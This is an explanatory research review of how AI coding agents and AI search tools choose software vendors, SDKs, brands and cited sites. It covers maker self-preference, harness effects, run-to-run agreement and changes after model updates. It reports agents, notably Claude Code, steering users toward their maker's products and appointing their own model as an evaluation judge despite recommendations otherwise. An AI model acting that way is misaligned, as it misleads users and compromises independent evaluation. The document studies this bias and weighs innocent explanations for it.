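An early choice of provider can carry over into files that have no technical need for it. In one project about storing program logs, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all used Amazon for the four core files. Nova Pro kept using Amazon for summaries, translation, safety checks and semantic search, while DeepSeek and Grok switched to other providers for those four features.

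Catal and colleagues measure what they call cascade lock-in by taking the runs whose first file uses the ecosystem of the model's maker and calculating that ecosystem's share of the last four files. The share was 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 66.1% for Nova Pro. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but only nine of that model's runs began with Alibaba's ecosystem.

This measure alone isn't enough to tell whether the first choice caused the later ones. A model that always picks Google would score 100% even if it chose independently for each file. The researchers therefore ran three more checks.

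The first compared affiliated models with the controls in scenarios where all of them started with the same provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google in 91.7% of later choices, against 45.2% for the controls. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro also stayed with their makers far more often than the controls, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not (48.9% against 46.5%). The controls' rates suggest that ordinary consistency, or a provider's suitability for the project, explains much of the persistence.

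The second check gives the best evidence of cause because the researchers chose the first provider themselves. They supplied a finished first file that used Google, Amazon or Microsoft–OpenAI and let three models write the rest. The later files kept the supplied provider 78.2% of the time when it was the model's maker and 50.3% of the time when it was a competitor. About three quarters of the switches away from the supplied provider went to the model's maker.

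In the third check, the model saw the later tasks only after it had written the first file. Persistence fell from 94.6% to 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 94.7% to 87.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but stayed at about 66% for Nova Pro. Planning ahead explains some of Gemini's persistence but little of Nova's.

Using several services from one provider can mean fewer accounts and bills for the user, so persistence isn't necessarily a mistake, though it makes the provider harder to replace. In existing projects, persistence may also work against the maker, since *Precedent or Intent?* found that agents tend to follow the code already there.

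### Comparing the makers' own agents

VIBench included no Claude model and ran every agent in third-party or general-purpose software, whereas most users get a model inside its maker's own harness. Ong chose two categories for the March comparison of Claude Code and Codex because Anthropic had bought a product in one (Bun, which runs JavaScript) and OpenAI had bought a product in the other (Statsig, a service for feature flags and experiments).

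Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of its answers, while Codex picked it in 13%. Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of its answers. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% but never made it the main choice. Both agents could therefore name the other company's product, but they rarely or never recommended it first.

A competitor's agent is a weaker baseline than an unaffiliated one. If unaffiliated agents picked Bun 30% of the time, 33 points of the 50-point gap would come from Claude Code picking it more often than they do, and 17 from Codex picking it less often. Large gaps also appeared for products that neither company owns. Codex picked Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code close to users, in 49% of answers, and Claude Code picked it in 9%. Ownership may have nothing to do with the gap for Bun either. A company may also buy a tool because its engineers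 and models already work well with it, in which case the preference would have existed before the purchase.

Ong and Vikati found a more extreme pattern in July, when they asked three agents which company's language model an app should use. Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. In English, the agents from Moonshot and Z.ai never made their own maker the main pick. Moonshot's Kimi K3 recommended Claude in 57% of its English answers, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 split its picks between OpenAI and Google. Claude Code therefore favored Anthropic in English by 43 percentage points over the Kimi baseline and by 100 points over the GLM baseline.

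Each model ran in its own maker's harness, so the results can't show whether Claude Code's preference comes from Claude or from the software around it.

### The same Claude model with and without Claude Code

*The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Free Systems, reports experiments that compared the two directly. The experiments began after a class used Claude Code to build a "council" of five companies' models and noticed that Claude Code always made Claude the chairman.

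The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex. In one, each agent completed 25 Python programs that needed to call a language model but did not yet include an AI library. The agent had to choose an SDK (software development kit), the library a program uses to access a company's service. The prompt either left the choice open, described Anthropic's and OpenAI's SDKs in identical terms, or claimed that the competitor's SDK was faster and better documented. Five repeats of each combination of agent, program and prompt gave 750 runs.

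When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's kit in more than 80% of runs, and Codex used OpenAI's in essentially every run. The claim about the competitor led Codex to switch in most runs, but Claude Code kept choosing Anthropic's.

In another experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for tasks such as patent examination and contract disputes, and appointed models to judge the results. Both nearly always appointed their own model when given a free choice. Codex chose its own model less consistently when it saw a list of candidates, and it accepted recommendations to appoint another model, while Claude Code mostly did not.

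The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the same tasks through the bare API, which lets a program send text to a model without a harness.

| Choice by Claude Opus 4.6 | In Claude Code | Bare API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's kit, free choice | over 80% | 22% |
| Anthropic's kit, after praise for OpenAI's | 88% | 16% |
| Claude as judge, after a recommendation of a competitor | 92% | 7% |

These differences are too large to be chance, and they show that Claude Code as a whole changed what this model picked on these tasks. The article goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the recommendation comes from the wrapper and not the model. The experiments did not test another company's model inside Claude Code, and such a model might not favour Anthropic there.

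Claude's resistance to the praise may also have been justified. The researchers had invented the performance figures, and in one run Claude reasoned that "the benchmarks seem designed to push toward OpenAI". Through the bare API, the same praise lowered Anthropic's share by only six points, but the model already preferred OpenAI's kit, so Anthropic's share had little room to fall.

The article gives no bare-API results for GPT-5.3, so it is unclear how much Codex's harness contributes. Codex chose OpenAI's kit in nearly every run, but Opus, a competitor's model, also chose it in most runs without a harness. Codex's result is therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than Claude Code's.

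#### The skill list and the model's identity

The researchers attribute Claude Code's preference for Anthropic's SDK mainly to its list of skills. One skill, claude-api, has instructions for writing programs that use Claude. The model starts with a short description of the skill and loads the rest only when needed. According to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, the skill should load when code already imports Anthropic's SDK or when the user asks for help with the Claude API, but not when code imports a competitor's SDK.

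The test programs met none of these conditions at the start. But Claude mentioned the skill's description in its reasoning before it settled on Anthropic, so it may have treated a rule about when to open the skill as a reason to choose the product. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's stated reasoning doesn't always show what caused its choice. When Claude chose itself as the judge, it did not mention the skill.

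Another possible cause is that the harness tells the model which product it is. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) reproduces the opening lines of both system prompts, which identify the agents as Claude Code and Codex. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that a line like this can have a strong effect on GPT-4o. On OpenAI's website, the model matched positive words with its own name and negative words with a competitor's in 90–98% of cases. Through the API, the figure was 51–53%, which is about chance. It rose to 91–94% when a single line told the model that it was ChatGPT, and the preference reversed when a line told it that it was a competing model.

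The assigned identity also affected which company GPT-4o preferred. It favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of word choices when told it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told it was a competitor. In more realistic tasks, such as rating a medical chatbot, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. This effect was much smaller than in the word tests, and none of the tasks involved writing code, but it could help explain why Claude chose itself as judge.

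Telling a model its identity is probably not enough on its own to make it recommend its maker. Moonshot's and Z.ai's harnesses presumably do this too, yet neither agent recommended its maker in English. The effect may differ between models, or Claude Code's skill list may add to it.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running Opus 4.6 with the identity line alone, the skill description alone, both, and neither. A simpler test would use Anthropic's setting for turning off the skills that come with Claude Code. If Anthropic's share fell from over 80% to near 22%, the skills would be the likely cause. If it hardly changed, the likely cause would be the identity line or another part of the harness.

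### Harmless explanations

A model may favor its maker's products because it knows them better. AI companies change their interfaces often, and outdated code may not run. Anthropic presents the skill as a way to supply current model names and settings. In its April 2026 announcement, a manager at CodeRabbit, a code-review company, says outdated knowledge of such interfaces often causes problems in live software. An agent with good instructions for one software kit and none for another could reasonably choose the first. Both companies stand to gain from this explanation, but it is easy to test by running the finished programs and checking whether those that use the maker's services fail less often. VIBench recorded which provider the code used but not whether the code worked.

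An agent's preference for its maker's products may also suit the customer. Someone already using Claude Code may prefer to deal with one company, and Amazon's customers may expect an Amazon model to suggest Amazon's services. Such bundling is common in software, and the user can object if the agent states its choice. This justification is weaker when the agent chooses a judge, because a judge should be independent and the agent's own work may be competing with the other candidates'.

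The agents in *The Quiet Bundling* did not always favour their makers. When the researchers randomly labelled Python code as the work of Claude, Codex or a person, neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label. *Style, Not Self* (2026) shows how a preference for familiar code can look like a preference for the maker. Claude preferred its own solutions to programming problems by 11.8 percentage points when it did not know who had written them, but the preference disappeared once the researchers made the code style uniform.

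Catal and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent, and the experiments do not show that any company trained its model to promote its own products. Intent matters little to a supplier that loses business, but the remedy depends on what caused the preference. A preference learned from training data is harder to correct than one caused by a misleading skill description, which can easily be rewritten.

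### Testing the model and the harness together

To separate the model's part from the harness's, researchers need to run at least two models in at least two harnesses, because a harness can affect one model more than another. If *p*(*m*, *h*) is the share that model *m* gives to a product in harness *h*, the difference between the effects of changing harness on models A and B is

[*p*(A, 2) − *p*(A, 1)] − [*p*(B, 2) − *p*(B, 1)]

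VIBench shows that a change of harness can affect two models' bias very differently. Catal and colleagues repeated their agentic test with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. With plain instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias hardly changed, from +39.3 in OpenCode to +41.3, while Nova Pro's fell from +51.0 to +26.2, a difference of about 27 points between the two changes. Although OpenAI makes the kit, the bias of its own models did not change significantly, rising slightly for GPT-5.4 and falling for GPT-5.4 Mini.

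The bare API is a useful comparison, but it is not a neutral version of the agent, because it also removes tools and project files that can legitimately affect a choice. Running several models in the same third-party harness is a better way to compare the models, but testing each model in its maker's harness is still necessary to find out what users will get.

Reading the system prompt isn't enough to show that a harness is neutral. Ong found no frameworks or databases named in the system prompts of Claude Code and Codex and concluded that the agents' preferences don't come from these prompts. That may be right for databases, but the experiments with Opus 4.6 suggest that other parts of a harness can influence which AI company an agent picks.

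Researchers also need to record the harness's version and its skills. Anthropic added the claude-api skill to Claude Code in March 2026, so tests of the same model, Opus 4.6, may give different results before and after that date. By the end of April, JetBrains, Warp and two other companies had included the skill in their own tools, so even a third-party harness may now come with instructions from one of the companies being compared.

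## Agreement across repeated runs, rewordings and sessions

A gap between two models or harnesses means little if each one's picks vary just as much when the same test is repeated. Run agreement, which measures this variation, is how often repeated runs with the same prompt, model and starting state give the same pick. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee perfect agreement. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that the load on a provider's servers can affect how they process a request, so identical calls can still give different answers.

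### Three identical runs

If runs are independent and option *i* has the same probability *p*ᵢ in each of them, the chance that three runs all agree is

*A*₃ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ³

The chance that three independent runs all pick the same product is 28% for the 60–40 split described earlier and 73% (0.9³ + 0.1³) for a 90–10 split. Even a product chosen 90% of the time will miss at least one of three runs more than a quarter of the time.

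In their February test of Claude Code, Ong and Vikati also found that all three runs agreed in 73% of cases, two of the three agreed in 25%, and all three differed in 2.5%. Agreement would average 73% if Claude Code chose between two products for every prompt and picked its favourite 90% of the time. It would also average 73% if the agent always gave the same answer to 64% of the prompts and chose evenly between two products for the other 36%. Three runs per prompt aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Ten would be, because all ten would agree for 35% of prompts in the first case and 64% in the second.

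The agreement rate between two runs is easier to compare across studies, and it can be calculated from these results. All three runs agreed in 73% of cases. In another 25%, only two agreed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. The rate for two runs is therefore 73% plus a third of 25%, or about 81%, close to the 79% implied by Claude Sonnet 5's repeated prompts in the July study.

### Agreement across wordings

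Ong and Vikati also counted how many of the five wordings of each need had the same leading pick. The average was 76%. This is close to the 73% for repeated runs, although that figure measures agreement between runs rather than between wordings.

| Category | All three runs agreed | Wordings with the same leader |
|---|---|---|
| Package manager | 93% | 3 of 5 |
| Automatic testing and release | 93% | 5 of 5 |
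| Databases | 80% | 5 of 5 |
| Authentication | 60% | 5 of 5 |
| Feature flags | 53% | 4 of 5 |
| Caching | 47% | at most 2 of 5 |
| Real-time features | 40% | at most 2 of 5 |

Claude Code almost always chooses the same package manager when a prompt is repeated, but rewording the prompt often changes the choice. For authentication, the most common choice is the same across all five wordings, although individual runs often disagree. Many of those disagreements probably come from the browser app, where the agent most often chose to write its own code, but no model made that choice more than half the time.

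The most frequently chosen product can stay the same even when individual runs vary, because it is determined from many answers. If an agent splits 60–40 between two products, three runs usually won't all agree, but the 60% product will still lead in roughly 85% of groups of 27 answers, the number that Ong and Vikati collected for each wording of the authentication request. Agreement between wordings on the leading product is therefore a poor guide to what one user will get from one request.

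Ong and Vikati's text contradicts their table on package managers. The text lists package managers among the categories where rewording matters least, but the table shows the same choice for only three of the five wordings. The detailed results support the table. In both the Next.js project and the browser app, each of the three models picked pnpm in exactly nine of 15 answers (60%). Each wording was run three times, so this is the expected result if three wordings always led to pnpm and two always led to something else.

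The published average of 76% also looks slightly too high. Even if all five of the least stable categories had the maximum of two matching wordings, the average over the 20 categories would be 74%.

The measured agreement between wordings also depends on how agreement is defined. For a test of consumer products in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, Amplifying checked whether the most common product appeared in at least 70% of the answers across all wordings. A product with 60% of the answers to every wording would fail that check but score 100% on the February measure.

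### Why more runs don't replace more prompts

Repeated runs of a prompt are not independent evidence about a category, and the effect is large for package managers. Overall, pnpm took 56% of picks, npm 23%, Bun 20% and Yarn less than 1%. If runs were independent draws from these shares, three runs would agree about 20% of the time. They agreed 93% of the time, so nearly all the variation is between prompts and projects. The same is true to a lesser degree of real-time features, where the runs agreed 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for independent draws from the overall shares.

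Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if runs of the same prompt always agree. For *n* prompts with *m* runs each, the variance of an observed share *p* is approximately

Var = *p*(1 − *p*) / (*nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets shows how much larger the variance is than it would be for *nm* independent answers. The table gives the standard error for a product with a 50% share when ρ is 0.8.

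| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 14.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 14.2 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |

Thirty prompts run once each give a more precise estimate than ten prompts run a hundred times. For package managers, the agreement rates imply a ρ of about 0.92. If the three models agree with one another as closely as repeated runs of one model do, the 135 answers contain about as much information as 16 independent ones. The 95% interval for pnpm's share would then be about 33–77%, compared with the published 48–64%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the same five wordings appear in all three projects.

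An experimenter can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole prompts, a method called the clustered bootstrap. A program draws prompts at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, and keeps every run of each prompt it draws. It then recalculates the share, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these shares is the interval. If the same wording appears in several projects, the program should draw each wording together with all its projects. With only five wordings, the interval will still be rough.

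Sielinski (2026) applies the bootstrap to citations in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*. In one sample of 200 queries about running gear, OpenAI's SearchGPT gave Tom's Guide 9.5% of its citations (interval 5.5–12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0–8.0%). Sielinski concludes from the overlap that the sample can't show which site is ahead, but two sites can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. A better check is to calculate the difference between the sites in every resample and see whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

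Sielinski also ran the 200 running-gear queries 25 times at ten-minute intervals, and Tom's Guide stayed in the lead. This is good evidence that Tom's Guide leads on those queries, but weaker evidence that it leads on running gear in general, because repeating the same queries doesn't show which source would lead on others.

Resampling prompts can miss variation that affects every prompt at once, such as a fault at the provider on the day of the test. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests of how citations overlap between days. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 76% of tests with 25 queries and 16% of tests with 1,600. Adding queries narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the error shared by all queries on the same day. Tests that compare days therefore need to resample days as well as queries.

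Some repetition is still necessary because, with one run per prompt, an experimenter can't tell whether a different pick on another day reflects chance or a real change. A few runs also can't establish that an agent never picks a product. If a product is absent from three runs of a prompt, its chance of being picked in each run could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A sensible design therefore uses many prompts with two or three runs each.

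### Brands and websites in AI search

Chat and search products often answer with a list of brands or websites, and two lists can differ in their items or their order. In late 2025, Rand Fishkin of the audience-research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells tracking of brands in AI answers, had volunteers submit the same 12 prompts repeatedly. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, with 60 to 100 runs of each prompt in each product. ChatGPT and Google returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026) gives Fishkin's more exact figures of one in 124 and one in 1,429.

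These numbers make the recommendations sound more random than they are, because two lists count as different if even one brand is added or missing. Suppose ten brands each appear independently in 70% of answers. Two answers will both include or both omit a given brand 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but they will match on all ten brands only 0.4% of the time. Fishkin found similar rates for the three brands mentioned most often for each prompt, which appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's.

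A brand's position in one answer reveals little, but its average position over many answers may be informative, just as a pick share is. Fishkin disagrees, concluding that position in the list is meaningless. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of ChatGPT's 71 answers and came first in about a third. If those lists usually named more than three hospitals, a random order would have put it first less often. Position matters for agents because an agent that has to act on one recommendation may take the first.

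The volunteers used their normal settings, so differences in their accounts, locations or saved memories may explain some of the variation. To study wording, Fishkin also asked 142 people to write their own request for headphones for a relative who travels. Hardly any two requests looked alike, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55–77% of the 994 answers, which works out to one answer per request from each of seven model families. Popular brands therefore remain common across many wordings, but without repeated runs of each wording, the test can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

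#### Cited websites

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, separated chance from change over time. They sent 32 German-language prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity every day for about six weeks, and later repeated each prompt up to ten times within a day. They compared the cited sources with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that two answers share by the number that appear in either:

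*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The average Jaccard similarity (*J*) between lists of sources was 0.34–0.42 on consecutive days, depending on the topic, and 0.32–0.43 within a day. Most of the variation from one day to the next therefore seems to be chance. When *J* is 0.35, two lists of the same length share 2*J*/(1 + *J*), or 52%, of their sources, so about 48% change overnight. Schulte and colleagues overstate this turnover when they interpret 0.35 as meaning that about 65% of sources change.

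Brand mentions were somewhat more consistent than sources, at 0.45–0.59 between days. They were less consistent within a day, at 0.33–0.48, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations changed over time. The two sets of answers come from different dates and include different proportions of the four products, so small differences between them mean little.

Mehri and colleagues made the same comparison within one dataset. They put 100 queries to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. The index for cited sites was 0.304 between answers on the same occasion and 0.279 between days. Differences between repeated requests on the same occasion accounted for 66% of the variation in whether a site appeared, and differences between days and occasions for under 4%. Like Gumshoe, Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of this kind, so they have an interest in showing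 that one measurement isn't enough, but the university study by Schulte and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

It is less clear which product is most consistent. Sielinski found a median index of 0.50 for Perplexity and about 0.30 for Gemini when he repeated queries on different days. In the same-day test by Schulte and colleagues, Gemini had the highest average, 0.51, and Perplexity scored 0.28. The studies differed in language, topics and how they collected the answers.

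Consistency also depends heavily on the question. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes asking a research assistant the same questions twice. The assistant cited 21 of its original 22 papers again for one question, but only 13 of 38 for another.

Single answers can vary a great deal while long-run totals remain steady. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers over 90 days. In the larger of their two collections, pages' citation counts on odd days had a correlation of 0.82 with their counts on even days. From this they estimate that only about 10% of the variation in 90-day totals is day-to-day chance. Single answers vary much more, partly because the search products write new queries each time a user asks a question.

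### What carries over between sessions

Tests of coding agents usually start each run from a clean state, but users often continue a project for weeks. An earlier choice can then carry over to a later session through saved memories, instruction files or the code.

Harnesses differ in what they save between sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found no memory between sessions in five agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions, while Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write standing instructions for itself. OpenCode saves the full record of a session so the user can resume it. Even without a memory feature, an agent may come across its earlier work. According to *Memorix* (2026), agents often reread patches, intermediate results and tool outputs from previous sessions.

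Instruction files can strongly affect which tools agents use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents used uv, a program for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a project's file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects whose files mention uv probably already use it, so the file may not account for the whole difference. If an agent records its own choice in such a file, later sessions may treat that choice as an instruction, even though no person made it.

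The harness also determines when the model sees these files. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found that Mistral's Vibe puts the top-level AGENTS.md file in the prompt but loads a subfolder's AGENTS.md only when the agent reads a file in that subfolder. Naming a vendor in a subfolder's file might therefore affect one task but not the next.

Existing code probably has the most reliable influence, given how closely agents followed it in *Precedent or Intent?*. But keeping a database the app already uses is usually sensible. A new project is more revealing because it has no code to preserve, so only a memory could lead the agent to favour the earlier vendor.

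Few experiments appear to have directly tested whether an agent's choice of vendor carries over between sessions. In one of the closest related tests, Reusens and colleagues found that examples of a user's past hotel choices strongly affected later choices. But they wrote that history into the prompt themselves, so the agent had not made the earlier choices or decided what to remember.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant personal memories affect professional tasks. For example, a memory that the user skims novels might lead an agent to choose a "quick" check of a large product catalogue when the task calls for a thorough one. Eight models completed 105 scenarios with no memories, neutral memories or memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift. With trait memories, 38–83% of the critical settings changed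 for the worse, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories.

The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce the largest possible effect, so these rates don't describe everyday use. When they replaced the memories with ones written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. They measured how the agent set up a given tool, not which tool it picked. A memory that the user is thrifty could plausibly also lead the agent to favour a vendor with a free tier, but they didn't test that.

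### Testing a continuing session

An agent may choose the same database in two consecutive sessions even if the first choice doesn't influence the second. If it picks Neon 90% of the time and Supabase 10%, it would repeat its choice in 82% of pairs of unconnected sessions (0.9² + 0.1²). The simplest test, checking whether the choice repeats, therefore can't show carry-over by itself.

It would be better for the experimenter to assign the first choice at random, as Catal and colleagues did when they supplied the first file of a project. Half the histories would show the agent installing Neon and half Supabase, with everything else the same. The carry-over effect is then

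*C* = P(Neon | Neon history) − P(Neon | Supabase history)

If an agent picks Neon in 70% of later sessions after a Neon history and in 40% after a Supabase history, the difference is 30 percentage points. Fresh sessions, which have no history, show how much each history changes the default. If the agent picked Neon in 65% of fresh sessions, the Neon history would have raised that rate by 5 points and the Supabase history would have lowered it by 25.

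To find out what makes the choice persist, the experimenter can save the project's code, instruction files and memory store after the first session, then give each one to a separate group of later sessions and all three to a fourth group. Each group should include requests in the old project and in a new one. A control group with neutral memories of similar length, like the one Dabas and colleagues used, would show whether the content of the memories matters or only their presence. All groups should run over the same period, so that a model update can't affect one group more than another.

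The harness should load the saved material in its usual way. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test that inserted project instructions into Claude's system prompt on every turn, which is a stronger intervention than letting the agent read a file once. Codex received them in the user's message, so the test couldn't cleanly compare the two agents. The experimenter also needs to record whether the memory reached the model. Even when it does, the model may not use it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

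When an agent picks Neon again in a later session, how to interpret the choice depends on the wording of the saved memory. If the memory says "The user prefers Neon", the agent is following the user, but "The last project used Neon" may record only the agent's own default. A test should include both wordings and compute its confidence intervals by resampling whole histories, because twenty later sessions that start from the same saved memory are no more independent than twenty runs of the same prompt.

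## Change after model updates, announced and unannounced

A default that holds across repeated runs can still change when the model does. Researchers have compared defaults over time in three ways. Some run the same test on one model name at two dates, which can reveal a silent update (an unannounced change by the provider to the model behind that name). Some compare a model with the version that replaced it. Others order several models by release date and treat the differences as a trend, although the models may also differ in size, price and purpose.

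### One model name, two months apart

The ACES researchers, who built the mock shop with randomly varied listings, ran their main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. They kept the prompt and the three model names the same, and each model made nearly 4,000 choices on each date. If β is the weight for the top row and all eight products are identical, the top row should get exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)) of the choices. The table applies this formula to their estimates of β.

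| Share of picks going to the top row | Early August | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 66% |

Claude and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Gemini's weight rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a difference of more than five standard errors. The cause is unknown, but Google may have changed the model or the software and hardware that run it.

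Gemini's response to the Overall Pick badge also seems to have grown. In August the badge raised a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 43%, and in September from 10% to 50%. This change is 2.8 standard errors, which would be convincing if it were the only comparison (*p* ≈ 0.005). But it is one of 30 comparisons (ten weights for each of three models), and dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 30 gives about 0.0017. The change in the badge effect doesn't pass this stricter test, though the change in the top-row preference does.

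The ten weights do not include θⱼ, the constant that comes closest to measuring a default preference for a product. Claude could therefore have switched from one stapler to another without any change in how it responds to price or position. Comparing results from two dates can also miss a temporary fault. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

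### From a preview to the release version

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash while the ACES researchers were writing their paper. They repeated the test that changes only the positions of the listings, this time with the new model, so the model was the main difference between the two runs.

Between the preview and the release, the best-selling office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa lost 25.1 percentage points of its category's picks, a Kenmore product lost 25.6, and an MROCO mouse pad lost 16.5. With roughly 1,000 trials per category for the preview and 490 for the release, the standard error of each difference is less than three points, so these losses are too large to be due to chance.

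The position effect reversed, from a slight advantage for the bottom row in the preview to an advantage for the top row in the release version. The weights imply that, among identical products, the top row would get 48% of picks from the preview and 64% from the release version. A seller who had paid for a place in the top row would have gained from a model update unrelated to the shop.

The later change, under the same model name, was about half as large when measured by the top-row weight. This comparison is rough because the two experiments varied different things, but it suggests that a model's choices can change even when its name doesn't.

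The later poster by Allouah and colleagues gives no second test date for its three newer models, so it can't show whether any of them has changed.

### Do newer models pick newer tools?

In their February test of Claude Code, Ong and Vikati describe a "recency gradient", meaning that newer models pick newer tools. Their best example is the choice of database library in the Next.js project. Prisma, released in 2019, fell from 79% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 0% with Opus 4.6, while Drizzle, released in 2022, rose from 21% to 100%. For background jobs in the same project, BullMQ (2019) fell from 50% to 40% and Inngest (2022) rose from 40% to 50%.

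These percentages represent very different amounts of change. The published shares and totals imply the following counts.

| Tool in the Next.js project | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | 11 of 14 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Drizzle | 3 of 14 | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| BullMQ | 5 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Inngest | 4 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 10 |

BullMQ fell by one pick between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The total variation distance between the two models' choices for background jobs is 0.20, and two samples of ten from the same distribution would differ by about 0.24 on average. The data therefore provide no evidence of a shift from BullMQ to Inngest.

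The move from Prisma to Drizzle is too large to dismiss in this way, but the evidence comes from five wordings of one request, each run three times. If Sonnet 4.5 preferred Prisma for four of the five wordings and Opus 4.6 preferred it for none, a test that counts each wording once gives *p* ≈ 0.05.

It is harder to show that recency caused the move. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are from the same generation of Claude but different tiers, with Opus the larger and more expensive, so the step from one to the other isn't an update. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 always chose Celery, while Opus 4.5 most often chose FastAPI's built-in BackgroundTasks. Only the comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 covers successive versions of one tier, and there Prisma fell from 40% to 0%.

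Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data explains the gradient. But Amplifying's July report lists the same training data cutoff, August 2025, for all three models, so the cutoff can't explain their different choices. The models may still have learned from different mixtures of data or received different later training.

Some choices in the July results also moved toward older tools. In the Python project, the February models favoured SQLModel, a database library from 2021. Claude Fable 5 chose SQLAlchemy, the 2006 library on which SQLModel is built, in 73% of its picks. For deploying the same project, Docker replaced the younger hosting service Railway as the most common choice. Fable still chose Drizzle over Prisma, by 13 picks to 1, but Opus 4.8, which has the same training cutoff, sometimes went back to Prisma.

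A fairer test of the claim would record the release year of every tool picked, average the years for each model across all categories, and compare successive models in the same tier. Choosing a few pairs of tools after seeing the results makes it easy to find a trend.

### The July repeat with newer Claude models

Of the 12 publications that Amplifying listed by October 2026, only the Fable study repeats the February test on newer models. It used the same prompts and projects with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and found that both wrote their own code more often than the earlier models did.

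| Self-written code, share of picks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Monitoring | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

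Amplifying writes that the increase "holds category by category", but only two of these six categories, caching and monitoring, rise at every step. Opus 4.8, for example, wrote its own email code as often as Sonnet 4.5 had. The percentages in the Opus column headings, which rise from 11.8% to 13.7% to 20.5%, are a cleaner comparison because those models belong to one tier.

Changing the denominator can distort a comparison over time. Opus 4.6's rate is 11.4% in the February report and 13.7% in the July report, although both are based on the same 92 picks. The February report divides by all 810 responses, while the July report divides by the 672 with a recorded pick. Comparing the February figure with Fable's 21.4% would overstate the increase by more than two points.

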